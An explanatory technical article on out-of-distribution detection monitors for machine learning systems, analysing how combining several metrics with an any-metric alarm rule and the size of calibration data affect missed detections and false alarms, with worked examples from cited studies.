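# Out-of-distribution alarms that any one of several metrics can trigger: missed detections, false alarms and training data

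## Monitors, metrics and the two kinds of error

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as a machine learning model's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. OOD detection is the task of recognising OOD inputs while the system runs. Where a mistake can hurt someone, as in self-driving cars, drones or surgical robots, engineers often pair the model with a monitor that checks its inputs, internal values or outputs during operation and can reject them. Many monitors compute several numbers, or metrics, for each input and raise an alarm if any one of them looks unusual. Adding a metric can help the monitor catch more OOD inputs, but can also cause more false alarms on in-distribution ones.

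### Silent failures and what an alarm does

A classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes will also put a picture of something else into one of the ten, and the answer gives no indication that the picture fits none of them. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) described such models as failing silently. When a network that recognises handwritten digits was given random noise, it assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Part of the cause is the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw class scores (its logits) into probabilities that add up to one. It uses exponentials, so a modest lead in raw score becomes a large lead in probability. Networks have improved in the decade since, but *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry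 and colleagues, 2026) still describes their confidence estimates as often unreliable.

Unfamiliar inputs come in several kinds that have little in common. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving model whose training classes do not include dogs, so it cannot correctly classify a dog crossing the road. Its other examples include a failing camera that adds noise, snow or fog that changes how familiar things look, and a pedestrian detector trained in summer that encounters people in winter clothes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) adds a vision model trained on daytime images but used at night, and a software module that assumes Celsius while the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit.

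A monitor's simplest response to such an input is to discard the model's output, but a moving machine usually needs more than that. According to Hodge and colleagues, an alarm may prompt a human operator to intervene or trigger a safe fallback with reduced performance. In aviation, the standard practice ASTM F3269 describes a monitor that checks the outputs of a complex function and switches control to a recovery function if they cross a preset limit. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) extends that pattern so that the monitor also checks the inputs.

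The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that detection alone cannot prevent harm, and that a safe stop does not complete the task. Its example is a robot carrying a mug towards an area it may no longer enter. Withholding the motion command leaves the robot holding the mug. It then needs a suitable surface within reach to put the mug down, and something has to check whether the task can continue, even if the alarm was false.

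### What a monitor measures

A metric is one number that the monitor computes for each input and compares with a threshold. The most basic metrics describe the raw input, and image brightness is the usual example. Torens and colleagues describe counting how often each brightness value occurs among the training images, then comparing every new image with that distribution. A night image is far darker than anything in a daytime training set. This check takes little computation and needs no access to the model's internals. However, brightness doesn't indicate what an image shows, since a dog in ordinary daylight barely changes it.

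Other metrics use the model's features, the values that one of its internal layers computes from the input. Networks tend to give similar features to images of the same class, so training images form clusters, and an input far from every cluster is suspicious. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured "far" with the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as large only if it is large compared with the normal spread of the data. In squared form it is

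D(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here f(x) is the list of feature values for input x, μ_c is the average list for training images of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary around their class averages and how they vary together. The minimum picks the nearest class. Suppose the features vary independently and a new input lies 6 units from the class average on one of them. That feature adds (6/2)² = 9 to the total if training images typically differ from the average by 2 units, but only (6/12)² = 0.25 if they typically differ by 12.

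The formula assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Real features can violate these assumptions badly. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested 44 models and found that the Mahalanobis distance worked much better on some than on others. They linked this to large differences in the length of the feature vectors, and rescaling every vector to the same length consistently improved the results. They still count Mahalanobis methods among the most effective for models at the scale of ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled photographs.

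The remaining common source of metrics is the model's own output. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability, the probability the model assigns to its top class. This can work despite the 91% result because the metric only has to rank inputs, which it does fairly well. A randomly chosen digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and calls the method a baseline that is still not trivial to beat.

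Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, argued that the softmax discards useful information. It depends only on the differences between logits, so a model that gives three classes the raw scores 11, 6 and 6 reports the same top probability (0.987) as one that gives them 5, 0 and 0. Their energy score keeps the overall level. In its simplest form it is

E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_C))

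where z₁ to z_C are the logits for the C classes. The two cases above have energies of about −11.0 and −5.0, and a higher energy means a less familiar input. Liu and colleagues show the same effect on real images. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, assigned a softmax confidence of 1.0 to a familiar photograph and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, which belongs to none of its classes. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

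In most of the literature, all these metrics count as OOD detection, but Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, reserve the term for checks on the input. They argue that an unusual feature value could come from an unusual input or from the model processing an ordinary one incorrectly, and that the monitor cannot distinguish the two cases.

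### Thresholds, false alarms and missed detections

Metrics are easier to use when larger values mean more unusual inputs. Energy already works that way. Engineers can replace softmax confidence with one minus the probability, and brightness with its distance from the training median. The monitor then alarms whenever the metric exceeds its threshold. Engineers commonly choose the threshold with a calibration set of in-distribution samples kept out of training. With 1,000 calibration images and a target false alarm rate of 5%, they would set the threshold at the value that 50 of the images exceed.

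A monitor makes a false alarm when it raises an alarm on an in-distribution input, and a missed detection when it raises no alarm on an OOD input. The false alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that trigger an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that trigger none. The detection rate is one minus the miss rate. For example, if a monitor receives 1,000 in-distribution images and 200 OOD images, and raises an alarm on 50 of the in-distribution images and 140 of the OOD images, its false alarm rate is 5%, its detection rate is 70% and its miss rate is 30%.

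For a single metric, raising the threshold reduces false alarms and increases misses. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. Researchers often summarise it by the area under the curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unusual than a random normal one. A metric that is no better than chance gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

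A deployed monitor runs at one threshold, however, and AUROC can favour the metric that does worse at that threshold. On the house-number images, Liu and colleagues report a slightly lower AUROC for energy than for softmax confidence (90.96% against 91.89%). But at a 5% false alarm rate, energy missed 35.59% of those images and softmax confidence 48.49%, so an engineer who can tolerate that rate should prefer energy here. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) call the choice of threshold a safety-critical design decision and complain that it gets little attention in standard evaluations.

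### When "false positive" means a missed detection

In everyday speech a false positive is a false alarm, but in much of the OOD literature it is a missed detection, because in-distribution examples are treated as the positive class. Hendrycks and Gimpel did this in one of their two set-ups, and many later papers kept that choice. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that other papers call OOD inputs positive, and that some never say which they mean. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, but it does change the most popular fixed-threshold metric, the false positive rate (FPR) at a 95% true positive rate (TPR).

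| Published term | If in-distribution is "positive" | If OOD is "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | One minus the false alarm rate | Detection rate |
| False positive rate | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
| FPR at 95% TPR | Miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate | False alarm rate at a 5% miss rate |
| True negative rate at 95% TPR | Detection rate at a 5% false alarm rate | Share of normal inputs accepted at a 5% miss rate |

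A paper could report either of two error rates as "FPR95", and the two can differ widely. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated scores for nine imaginary detectors. One of them raises alarms on 46% of normal inputs when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of OOD inputs, and misses 80% of OOD inputs when its threshold is set for a 5% false alarm rate.

Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of normal inputs raise alarms, then report the share of OOD inputs missed. They call this the false positive rate because they count in-distribution inputs as positive. Across six OOD image sets, their CIFAR-10 network missed 51.04% on average with softmax confidence and 33.01% with energy. Lee and colleagues also count in-distribution inputs as positive but report true negatives, so their figures are detection rates. On the house-number images, with a network trained on CIFAR-10, softmax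 confidence detected 32.47% at a 5% false alarm rate and the plain Mahalanobis distance detected 54.51%. Adding a small perturbation to each input before scoring it, and combining scores from several layers, raised the Mahalanobis figure to 96.42%. Softmax confidence missed about 68% of these images in Lee and colleagues' paper and 48% in Liu and colleagues'. The two papers used different networks, and error rates depend on the model as much as on the metric.

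Dario and colleagues use yet another convention, counting a wrong output from the model as a positive. They report three shares of all inputs: safety gain (model errors that the monitor rejects), residual hazard (model errors that it lets through) and availability cost (correct outputs that it rejects). These shares cannot replace the miss rate and the false alarm rate, because a model can handle an unusual input correctly and get a familiar one wrong.

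### Several metrics, one alarm

Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared many metrics on several image sets and two types of network, and found that none was best overall. Scores based on output probabilities were best at picking out the model's mistakes on familiar data. For inputs further from the training data, metrics built on the geometry of the features did better on one type of network, and a different pair of metrics held up well on the other. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input will come next therefore has a clear reason to combine metrics that miss different kinds of input.

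A second reason for using several metrics is to help choose the response. Hodge and colleagues want monitors to be multi-faceted because a vehicle may need to treat a blurred road sign differently from a sign it has never seen. A monitor that keeps its metrics separate can at least log which one crossed its threshold.

The any-metric rule is the simplest way to turn several metrics into one decision. Let T_1(x) to T_K(x) be the values of K metrics for an input x, each oriented so that larger means more unusual, and let t_1 to t_K be their thresholds. The monitor raises an alarm if

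T_k(x) > t_k for at least one k from 1 to K.

The monitor combines its K metrics with a logical OR, so it raises an alarm if any metric exceeds its threshold. Dario and colleagues built their input monitor for runway images this way. They measured brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how disordered the image is) and the amount of edges in every training image, fitted a distribution to each property, and cut off the extreme ends, for example at the 1% quantile. A new image triggers an alarm if any of its four values falls outside its range. The alarm doesn't depend on how many values fall outside or by how much, so an image with slightly too few edges triggers the same alarm as one outside all four ranges.

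## How the any-metric rule changes misses and false alarms

How much an added metric reduces misses and increases false alarms depends on each metric's error rate and on how often the metrics err on the same inputs.

### Independent metrics

Let a_k be the false alarm rate of metric k on its own and b_k its miss rate. Metrics are independent on a group of inputs if knowing which of them have crossed their thresholds does not change the probability that another one will. The probabilities then multiply. The monitor misses an OOD input only if every metric misses it. An in-distribution input stays below all K thresholds with probability (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − a_K), and it triggers an alarm in every other case, so

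combined false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − a_K)

combined miss rate = b₁ × b₂ × … × b_K

The runway monitor of Dario and colleagues uses four metrics. If the metrics are independent and each has a false alarm rate of 1%, together they raise false alarms on 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9% of normal inputs. Cutting off 1% at both the low and the high end of each metric raises the individual rates to 2% and the total to 7.8%. With eleven independent metrics at 5% each, the total is 1 − 0.95¹¹ = 43%. *Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models* (2022) applies the same arithmetic to a growing collection of detectors and points out that the error probability approaches 100%. At 5% each, fourteen independent detectors reject more than half of all normal inputs.

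Misses also fall quickly if the metrics are independent on OOD inputs. Four such metrics that each miss half of the OOD inputs would together miss only 0.5⁴ = 6.25%, an excellent trade for a false alarm rate of 3.9%. But metrics often aren't independent on OOD inputs, so the reduction in misses may be smaller.

### Limits that hold without independence

Regardless of how the metrics are related, the combined false alarm rate is at least the largest a_k and at most the sum of all the a_k. It can't be lower than the largest a_k because every false alarm from that metric is also a false alarm from the monitor. It equals the sum only if no normal input crosses more than one threshold. Statisticians call the upper limit the union bound. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives the same upper limit for pairs of medical tests, where the any-metric rule is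 called "believe the positive".

The combined false alarm rate is between 1% and 4% for four metrics at 1% each, and between 5% and 55% for eleven at 5% each. If the four metrics are independent, the rate is 3.9%, almost at the upper limit, because two events that each happen 1% of the time rarely coincide by chance. An engineer who plans for the sum of the four rates therefore overestimates the combined rate only slightly if the metrics are independent. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate among the metrics, relies on this upper limit.

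The combined miss rate is never above the smallest b_k, because the monitor catches everything that its best metric catches. It can be far lower, even zero. Suppose half of the OOD inputs are night images and half are daylight images of dogs. Brightness catches all the night images and none of the dog images, and a feature distance does the opposite. Each metric misses 50% of the inputs. The independence formula gives a combined miss rate of 25%, but together the metrics miss nothing. If both metrics caught only the night images, the combined miss rate would still be 50%.

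### Metrics that make the same errors

For two metrics, one extra term in each formula accounts for the dependence:

combined false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) − c_in

combined miss rate = b₁ × b₂ + c_out

Here c_in is the covariance of the two alarms on in-distribution inputs. It equals the share of those inputs on which both metrics alarm, minus the share expected by chance, a₁ × a₂. Similarly, c_out is the covariance on OOD inputs. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* also uses separate covariances for people with and without a disease.

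A positive covariance between two metrics' alarms lowers the combined false alarm rate and raises the combined miss rate, compared with independent metrics. Suppose each metric has a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 30%. If they are independent, the combined rates are 9.75% for false alarms and 9% for misses. With a correlation of 0.5 on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, they are 7.4% and 19.5%. With a correlation of 1, they are 5% and 30%, the same as for one metric alone. A second metric that mostly repeats the first one's alarms therefore adds few false alarms but catches few of the inputs the first one misses.

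*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which patients took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice, and a positive result on either occasion counted as an alarm. The first test found 9 of 10 cancers and gave false alarms for 129 of 1,299 patients without cancer. Adding the second test raised false alarms to 177 but found no more cancers, because it missed the same patient as the first. If the two tests had been equally accurate and independent, together they should have missed only 1% of cancers.

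The robot monitor in *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern. It combines a detector that checks the current camera image for signs of failure with a predictor that estimates where the robot's planned actions will lead, and applies the any-metric rule to their two scores. The researchers counted its alarms in 150 simulated runs for each of two robot control models, OpenVLA and π₀. Here, failed runs correspond to OOD inputs and successful runs to normal ones. The table compares the independence formulas' predictions with the observed results.

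| Monitor | False alarms if independent | False alarms observed | Misses if independent | Misses observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated stool test | 18.9% | 13.6% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| Robot monitor, OpenVLA | 32.8% | 28.0% | 9.1% | 17.3% |
| Robot monitor, π₀ | 4.4% | 3.3% | 6.5% | 15.0% |

In all three cases the formula somewhat overestimates false alarms and badly underestimates misses. The stool test's miss rate is based on only ten cancers, but the robot miss rates are based on 75 and 60 failures, and they were about double the predicted rates.

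One likely reason is that some inputs are harder than others for every metric. Suppose half of the OOD inputs are so strange that two metrics both catch all of them, while the other half resemble the training data and each metric misses 60% of them, independently of the other. Each metric then misses 30% overall, so the formula predicts a combined miss rate of 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. But both metrics miss 36% of the harder half, which is 18% of all the OOD inputs.

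An engineer can estimate c_in from the calibration set, but that gives little information about c_out, because metrics vary with ordinary conditions such as weather or camera angle on normal inputs and with whatever has gone wrong on OOD inputs. For example, brightness and the amount of edges might be unrelated among clear daytime photographs but both drop sharply at night, so the second metric would add nothing to the detection of night images.

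The relationship between metrics can also vary with the kind of OOD input. In *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) recorded which of eleven metrics crossed their thresholds on a network trained on CIFAR-10. Mahalanobis distances from the second, third and fifth measured layers were useful on three collections of unfamiliar photographs but unlikely to be useful on house numbers. The distance from the fourth layer was more useful on house numbers than on the other three collections, so no single correlation between the second- and fourth-layer distances could describe all of these cases.

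### Fixed thresholds and a fixed false alarm rate

Whether an extra metric reduces misses depends on what the engineer does with the existing thresholds. If they stay unchanged, the monitor still raises every alarm it raised before and may raise new ones, so misses cannot increase and false alarms cannot decrease.

In the robot monitor, the number of extra failures caught by adding a second metric can differ widely from the number of extra false alarms. For OpenVLA, the predictor alone caught 58 of 75 failures and gave 13 false alarms in 75 successful runs. Adding the detector caught 4 more failures and caused 8 more false alarms. For π₀, adding the detector caught 9 more failures, out of 60, and caused one more false alarm in 90 successful runs. Combining the two also gave earlier warnings, since the monitor reacts to whichever alarm comes first. For OpenVLA, the average alarm came 33% of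 the way through a failed run, compared with 41% for the predictor alone and 45% for the detector alone, counting missed failures as alarms at the end of the run.

A fall in misses at fixed thresholds is weak evidence that an added metric is useful. Even a random number generator that alarms on 5% of inputs would catch 5% of the OOD inputs that the other metrics miss, and it would raise false alarms on 5% of the normal inputs that they accept.

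The fairer comparison keeps the overall false alarm rate fixed. Each threshold then usually has to become stricter to offset the new metric's false alarms, so the old metrics lose some of their detections. Misses go up if the new metric can't make up for that loss.

Suppose two independent metrics each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on in-distribution inputs. On OOD inputs, the first metric's mean rises to 3 and the second metric's distribution stays the same.

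| Monitor | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| First metric alone, threshold 1.64 | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Both metrics, both thresholds 1.64 | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Both metrics, both thresholds 1.96 | 4.9% | 14.5% |

Adding the useless second metric raises the miss rate from 8.8% to 14.5% once the threshold is adjusted to bring the false alarm rate back to about 5%. With the threshold unchanged, the second metric appears to help slightly.

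The same thing can happen with real metrics. Magesh and colleagues compared combinations at a fixed overall false alarm rate of 10%, using a refined version of the any-metric rule that can also respond to several moderately unusual values. Their metrics included Mahalanobis distances from four layers, energy, and Gram scores, which check whether the relationships between a layer's features stay within the range seen in training. These are the miss rates for one of their networks, a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10:

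| Metrics | ImageNet pictures missed | House numbers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distances | 4.8% | 6.8% |
| Gram scores | 19.9% | 10.1% |
| Energy | 5.1% | 57.6% |
| Mahalanobis and Gram | 7.2% | 5.8% |
| Mahalanobis and energy | 1.9% | 6.0% |
| All three | 2.8% | 5.4% |

Adding Gram scores to the Mahalanobis distances raised misses on ImageNet pictures by half and lowered them on house numbers. A metric's miss rate when used alone does not reliably predict whether adding it will help. Energy alone missed more than half of the house numbers, yet adding it to the Mahalanobis distances reduced misses slightly, presumably because it caught some of the few that the distances missed.

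### One large shift or several small ones

The simplest alternative to the any-metric rule is to add the metrics together and compare the sum with a single threshold. Magesh and colleagues use two independent, normally distributed metrics to show that either approach can miss fewer out-of-distribution inputs than the other at the same false alarm rate.

As before, both metrics have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on in-distribution inputs. The any-metric monitor tests each at 2.5%, which puts both thresholds at 1.96 and the overall false alarm rate at 1 − 0.975² = 4.9%. The sum of the two metrics has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so a threshold of 2.33 gives it a false alarm rate of 5%. The detection rates then depend on how far OOD inputs shift the average of each metric:

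| Shift (first metric, second metric) | Any-metric rule detects | Sum detects |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 17% | 5% |
| (3, 0) | 85% | 68% |
| (1, 1) | 31% | 41% |

In the first case the two shifts cancel, so the sum has the same distribution on OOD inputs as on normal ones, and its detection rate is no higher than its false-alarm rate. A negative shift means that OOD inputs score as more ordinary than real training data on that metric, which can happen when a classifier is unusually confident about an image unlike any it was trained on.

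In the second case only the first metric shifts, and it exceeds 1.96 on 85% of OOD inputs. The sum also shifts by 3, but it includes the random variation of the second metric, which makes the shift harder to distinguish from chance. In the third case each metric shifts by 1, so the sum shifts by 2, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The any-metric monitor checks each metric separately, so it raises no alarm when both are somewhat high but neither exceeds its threshold.

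The gap in detection rate between the any-metric rule and the sum widens with more metrics. With ten independent metrics and an overall false alarm rate of 5%, the any-metric rule detects a shift of 3 in one metric 68% of the time, and the sum detects it 24% of the time. If all ten metrics shift by 1, the any-metric rule detects the change 45% of the time and the sum 94%.

Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010) studied the same contrast in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*. Their pooled test adds up squared values, so opposite shifts can't cancel, but it also adds random variation from every measurement that hasn't shifted. To detect a single shifted measurement among p, it needs a shift that grows like p^(1/4), whereas a test on the largest value needs only about √(2 log p). For 10,000 measurements, these expressions equal 10 and 4.3 standard deviations. Pooling is essentially optimal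 once roughly √p or more of the measurements shift, or 100 out of 10,000. These results describe the limit of very large p, so they support the direction of the effect in a monitor with four or eleven metrics but not its size.

*TFisher Tests* (2018) gives a similar principle for combining statistical tests. The most extreme results should get more weight when signals are few and strong, and all results should be weighted more evenly when signals are many and weak.

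Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, are more sceptical about relying on the most extreme result. They cite a 1954 theorem by Allan Birnbaum, which implies that every sensible way of combining independent tests is the best one against some kind of deviation. Summing the metrics is best when they are normally distributed and all shift by the same amount. For the rule that uses only the most extreme result, they find an odd deviation in which one metric shifts and the others behave as usual, except that they can never be more extreme than the shifted one. They conclude that the rule is very hard to justify in practice.

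That objection concerns exact optimality, but an engineer can accept a rule that is close to optimal. If one metric shifts by 3 and every metric is equally likely to be the one that shifts, the best possible test adds up exp(3T_k) over all the metrics. A metric with the value 3 adds about 8,100 to that total and a metric with the value 1 adds about 20, so the largest value nearly always decides the outcome. The any-metric rule approximates this test well only when the shift is large.

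The rule therefore suits a monitor whose OOD inputs are likely to disturb one metric strongly, when nobody knows in advance which one. An engineer who knew could test that metric alone and detect 91% of the inputs in the (3, 0) example, instead of 85%. The rule detects fewer because it also tests the other metric, and the loss grows with each metric added. With ten metrics, detection drops to 68%.

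There is some evidence that this is common. *Are all outliers alike?* (2021) sorts OOD inputs into several types and finds that existing detectors, each built around a single signature, fail on particular types. At a false alarm rate of 10% on the DenseNet above, energy alone caught 42% to 97% of OOD images, depending on the collection they came from, while all nine metrics together caught 95% to 98%.

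Designers of robot monitors have chosen the rule for this reason. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) presents Sentinel, which raises an alarm if either of two detectors does. One detector, STAC, measures whether the robot's successive plans are consistent, and the other uses a vision-language model to judge whether the task is progressing. Tuning weights for the two scores might have required examples of robot failures, which the designers assumed they didn't have. They accepted that the two false alarm rates could add up in the worst case, provided both were low. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that STAC had a false alarm rate of 7% but caught only 12% of the failures in which the robot stopped making progress. STAC and an improved vision-language model, which also had a false alarm rate of 7%, together caught 88% of failures and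 raised false alarms on 11% of successful runs.

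## How the number of training samples affects the false alarm rate

Engineers usually set thresholds from normal samples in one of two ways. The range rule raises an alarm when a new value is below the smallest or above the largest sample value. With this rule, adding samples lowers the false alarm rate but raises the miss rate. The quantile rule sets the threshold so that a chosen share of the samples, such as 5%, exceeds it. Adding samples then barely changes the average false alarm rate but makes the actual rate more predictable.

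### The range rule

Suppose an engineer records one metric on n normal inputs, and then another normal input arrives. If all n + 1 inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, they are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. The newest value is then the largest of the n + 1 with probability 1/(n + 1), and the smallest with the same probability. It falls outside the earlier range only in those two cases, so

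false alarm rate of one metric = 2/(n + 1)

This holds for any continuous distribution. If values can tie, as brightness levels can, the rate can only be lower. A new input stays inside the range of one metric with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), so for K independent metrics

combined false alarm rate = 1 − ((n − 1)/(n + 1))^K

Without independence, the union bound still limits the combined rate to 2K/(n + 1).

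The last two columns of the table show how a larger n increases missed detections. They are for the normally distributed metric from the earlier examples, whose mean rises from 0 to 3 standard deviations on OOD inputs. The miss rate is for that metric alone, with the upper edge of the range at its expected position.

| Samples n | False alarms, one metric | False alarms, ten independent metrics | Expected upper edge | Misses |
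|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% | 18% | 2.5 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.2 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 3.9 | 80% |

The number of training samples therefore affects the monitor's sensitivity, even if nobody intended it to. A team that collects a hundred times more data and rebuilds its monitor gets far fewer false alarms, but the new monitor misses most of the inputs the old one caught.

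On average, only about five of the 9,000 samples added between n = 1,000 and n = 10,000 extend a metric's range. How far they extend it depends on the metric. The range of a metric with a hard limit, such as a probability, stops growing near that limit. But if the chance of exceeding a value t falls only as 1/t², a hundredfold increase in n makes the upper edge about ten times as large. One corrupted sample can also widen the range permanently. If the training set includes a black frame recorded with the lens cap on, the brightness range extends to zero, and the brightness check never raises an alarm on a dark image.

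### Box monitors

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) applied the range rule to the neurons of image classifiers. The method runs the trained network on its training images and stores, for each class, the smallest and largest output of every neuron in a chosen layer. These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. The network then predicts a class for each new image, and the monitor raises an alarm if the neuron outputs fall outside the box for that class. One neuron outside its range is enough, so this is the any-metric rule with dozens of metrics.

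The tutorial by Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, traces the idea to two papers that proposed it independently at about the same time. In the version it describes, a small margin δ widens each range:

lower limit of neuron i = smallest training value − δ

upper limit of neuron i = largest training value + δ

The union bound roughly shows how much data a box without a margin needs. For handwritten digits, Henzinger and colleagues had about 6,000 training images per class and a last hidden layer of 40 neurons, so the false alarm rate from that layer should be at most 80/6,001, or 1.3%. Their traffic-sign network had 84 neurons in that layer and fewer than 1,000 images per class. With 900 images, the bound is 168/901, or 19%, and the rate would be 17% if the neurons were independent. Real neurons are correlated, and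 many output zero on a large share of inputs, so the rate could be well below that. Still, Henzinger and colleagues found that they had too little traffic-sign data for their usual settings, and they enlarged those boxes by 10%.

A single box can also miss OOD inputs. If the images of a class form two separate clusters, a box around both includes the empty space between them, and an OOD input that falls there triggers no alarm. Henzinger and colleagues split each class into clusters and build a box around each, so the monitor raises an alarm only if an input is outside every box for the predicted class. This reduces misses, but each box is built from fewer samples. If ten clusters share the 6,000 images of a digit equally, the bound for each box rises from 1.3% to 80/601, or 13%, although some inputs that fall outside their own cluster's box may fall inside a neighbouring one. For the traffic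 signs, they used coarser clusters as well as larger boxes.

*Outside the Box* proves that such a monitor never rejects an image used to build it, and that further training data can only enlarge the boxes. It calls a box converged when no further input of the class could enlarge it, and shows that a converged box gives no false alarms on correctly classified inputs. A box for a normally distributed neuron value never converges, because a more extreme value is always possible. The paper simulates convergence by adding the test images of the known classes to the boxes. This necessarily removed the false alarms on those images, and often barely reduced detection. But for the digits it added at most 10,000 images to 60,000, an increase that hardly changes the range of a normally distributed value.

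Enlarging the boxes is a more direct way to reduce false alarms. For each digit image outside its box, Henzinger and colleagues calculated how much the box would have to grow to include it. With five known classes, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed every false alarm in the test set. The required growth is a single number per image, so exchangeability applies to it too. With about 5,000 test images from the known classes, the probability that the next normal image needs more growth than all of them is about 1/5,001, or 0.02%.

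In *LoRA-BAM*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025) show that enlarging the boxes increases missed detections. They fine-tuned a small language model on medical exam questions and built boxes around clusters of its internal features for those questions. They extended each side of a box by a multiple of the standard deviation within its cluster. They used reworded medical questions as normal inputs and questions about other subjects as OOD inputs.

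| Extension, in standard deviations | Reworded medical questions rejected | Nutrition questions caught | Law questions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64.4% | 95% | 92% |
| 0.4 | 45.4% | 82% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 52% | 68% |
| 1.0 | 9% | 39% | 55% |

No extension in the table gives both few false alarms and few misses. Wu and colleagues improved the trade-off by changing the features. They trained the model to give a question and its rewording similar internal values. They also used the quantile rule to set the box size, choosing the extension so that 95% of medical calibration questions passed. The monitor then rejected 3% of the reworded questions and caught 91% of the nutrition questions, compared with 7% and 35% for a Mahalanobis distance on the same model.

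### The quantile rule

An engineer using the quantile rule chooses the false alarm rate first and then finds the threshold that gives it. A convenient way to do this is the conformal p-value, the rank of a new input among the calibration samples. For a metric T whose larger values are more unusual, it is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration values at least as large as T(x)) / (n + 1)

If 24 of 999 calibration values are at least as large as the value for a new input x, its p-value p(x) is 25/1,000, or 0.025. The monitor raises an alarm if p(x) is at most the target false alarm rate α. Because a new normal input is exchangeable with the n calibration samples, it is equally likely to take any rank among them. The average false alarm rate is therefore ℓ/(n + 1), where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. For a target of 5%, the average rate is 4.95% with 100 calibration samples and 4.995% with 1,000.

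This average covers all the calibration sets that an engineer might have drawn. A real monitor has one set, and its threshold may be too low or too high. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use an earlier result that describes the variation exactly. The monitor raises an alarm on every value that reaches the ℓ-th largest calibration value, and the share of a continuous distribution above that point follows a Beta distribution:

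realised false alarm rate ~ Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ)

The false alarm rate has mean m = ℓ/(n + 1) and standard deviation √(m(1 − m)/(n + 2)). The table gives the results for a target of 5%.

| Calibration samples | Standard deviation | Range for 90% of calibration sets | Average rate with a stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 points | 2.0% to 8.9% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 3.9% to 6.2% | 4.1% |
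| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 4.6% to 5.4% | 4.7% |

Lower targets need more samples for the same relative precision, because the spread of the false alarm rate relative to the target is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα). A 1% target needs about five times as many samples as a 5% target. Bates and colleagues point out that even with 1,600 samples, the false alarm rate of a monitor with a 1% target could quite possibly exceed 1.5%. Under the Beta distribution, the chance of this is about 3%.

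*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) applies the same distribution to robot tasks with 500, 100 and 30 calibration runs. The task with 30 runs, which used the block game Jenga, had a target false alarm rate of 10%. Its realised rate has a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points and a 4% chance of exceeding 20%.

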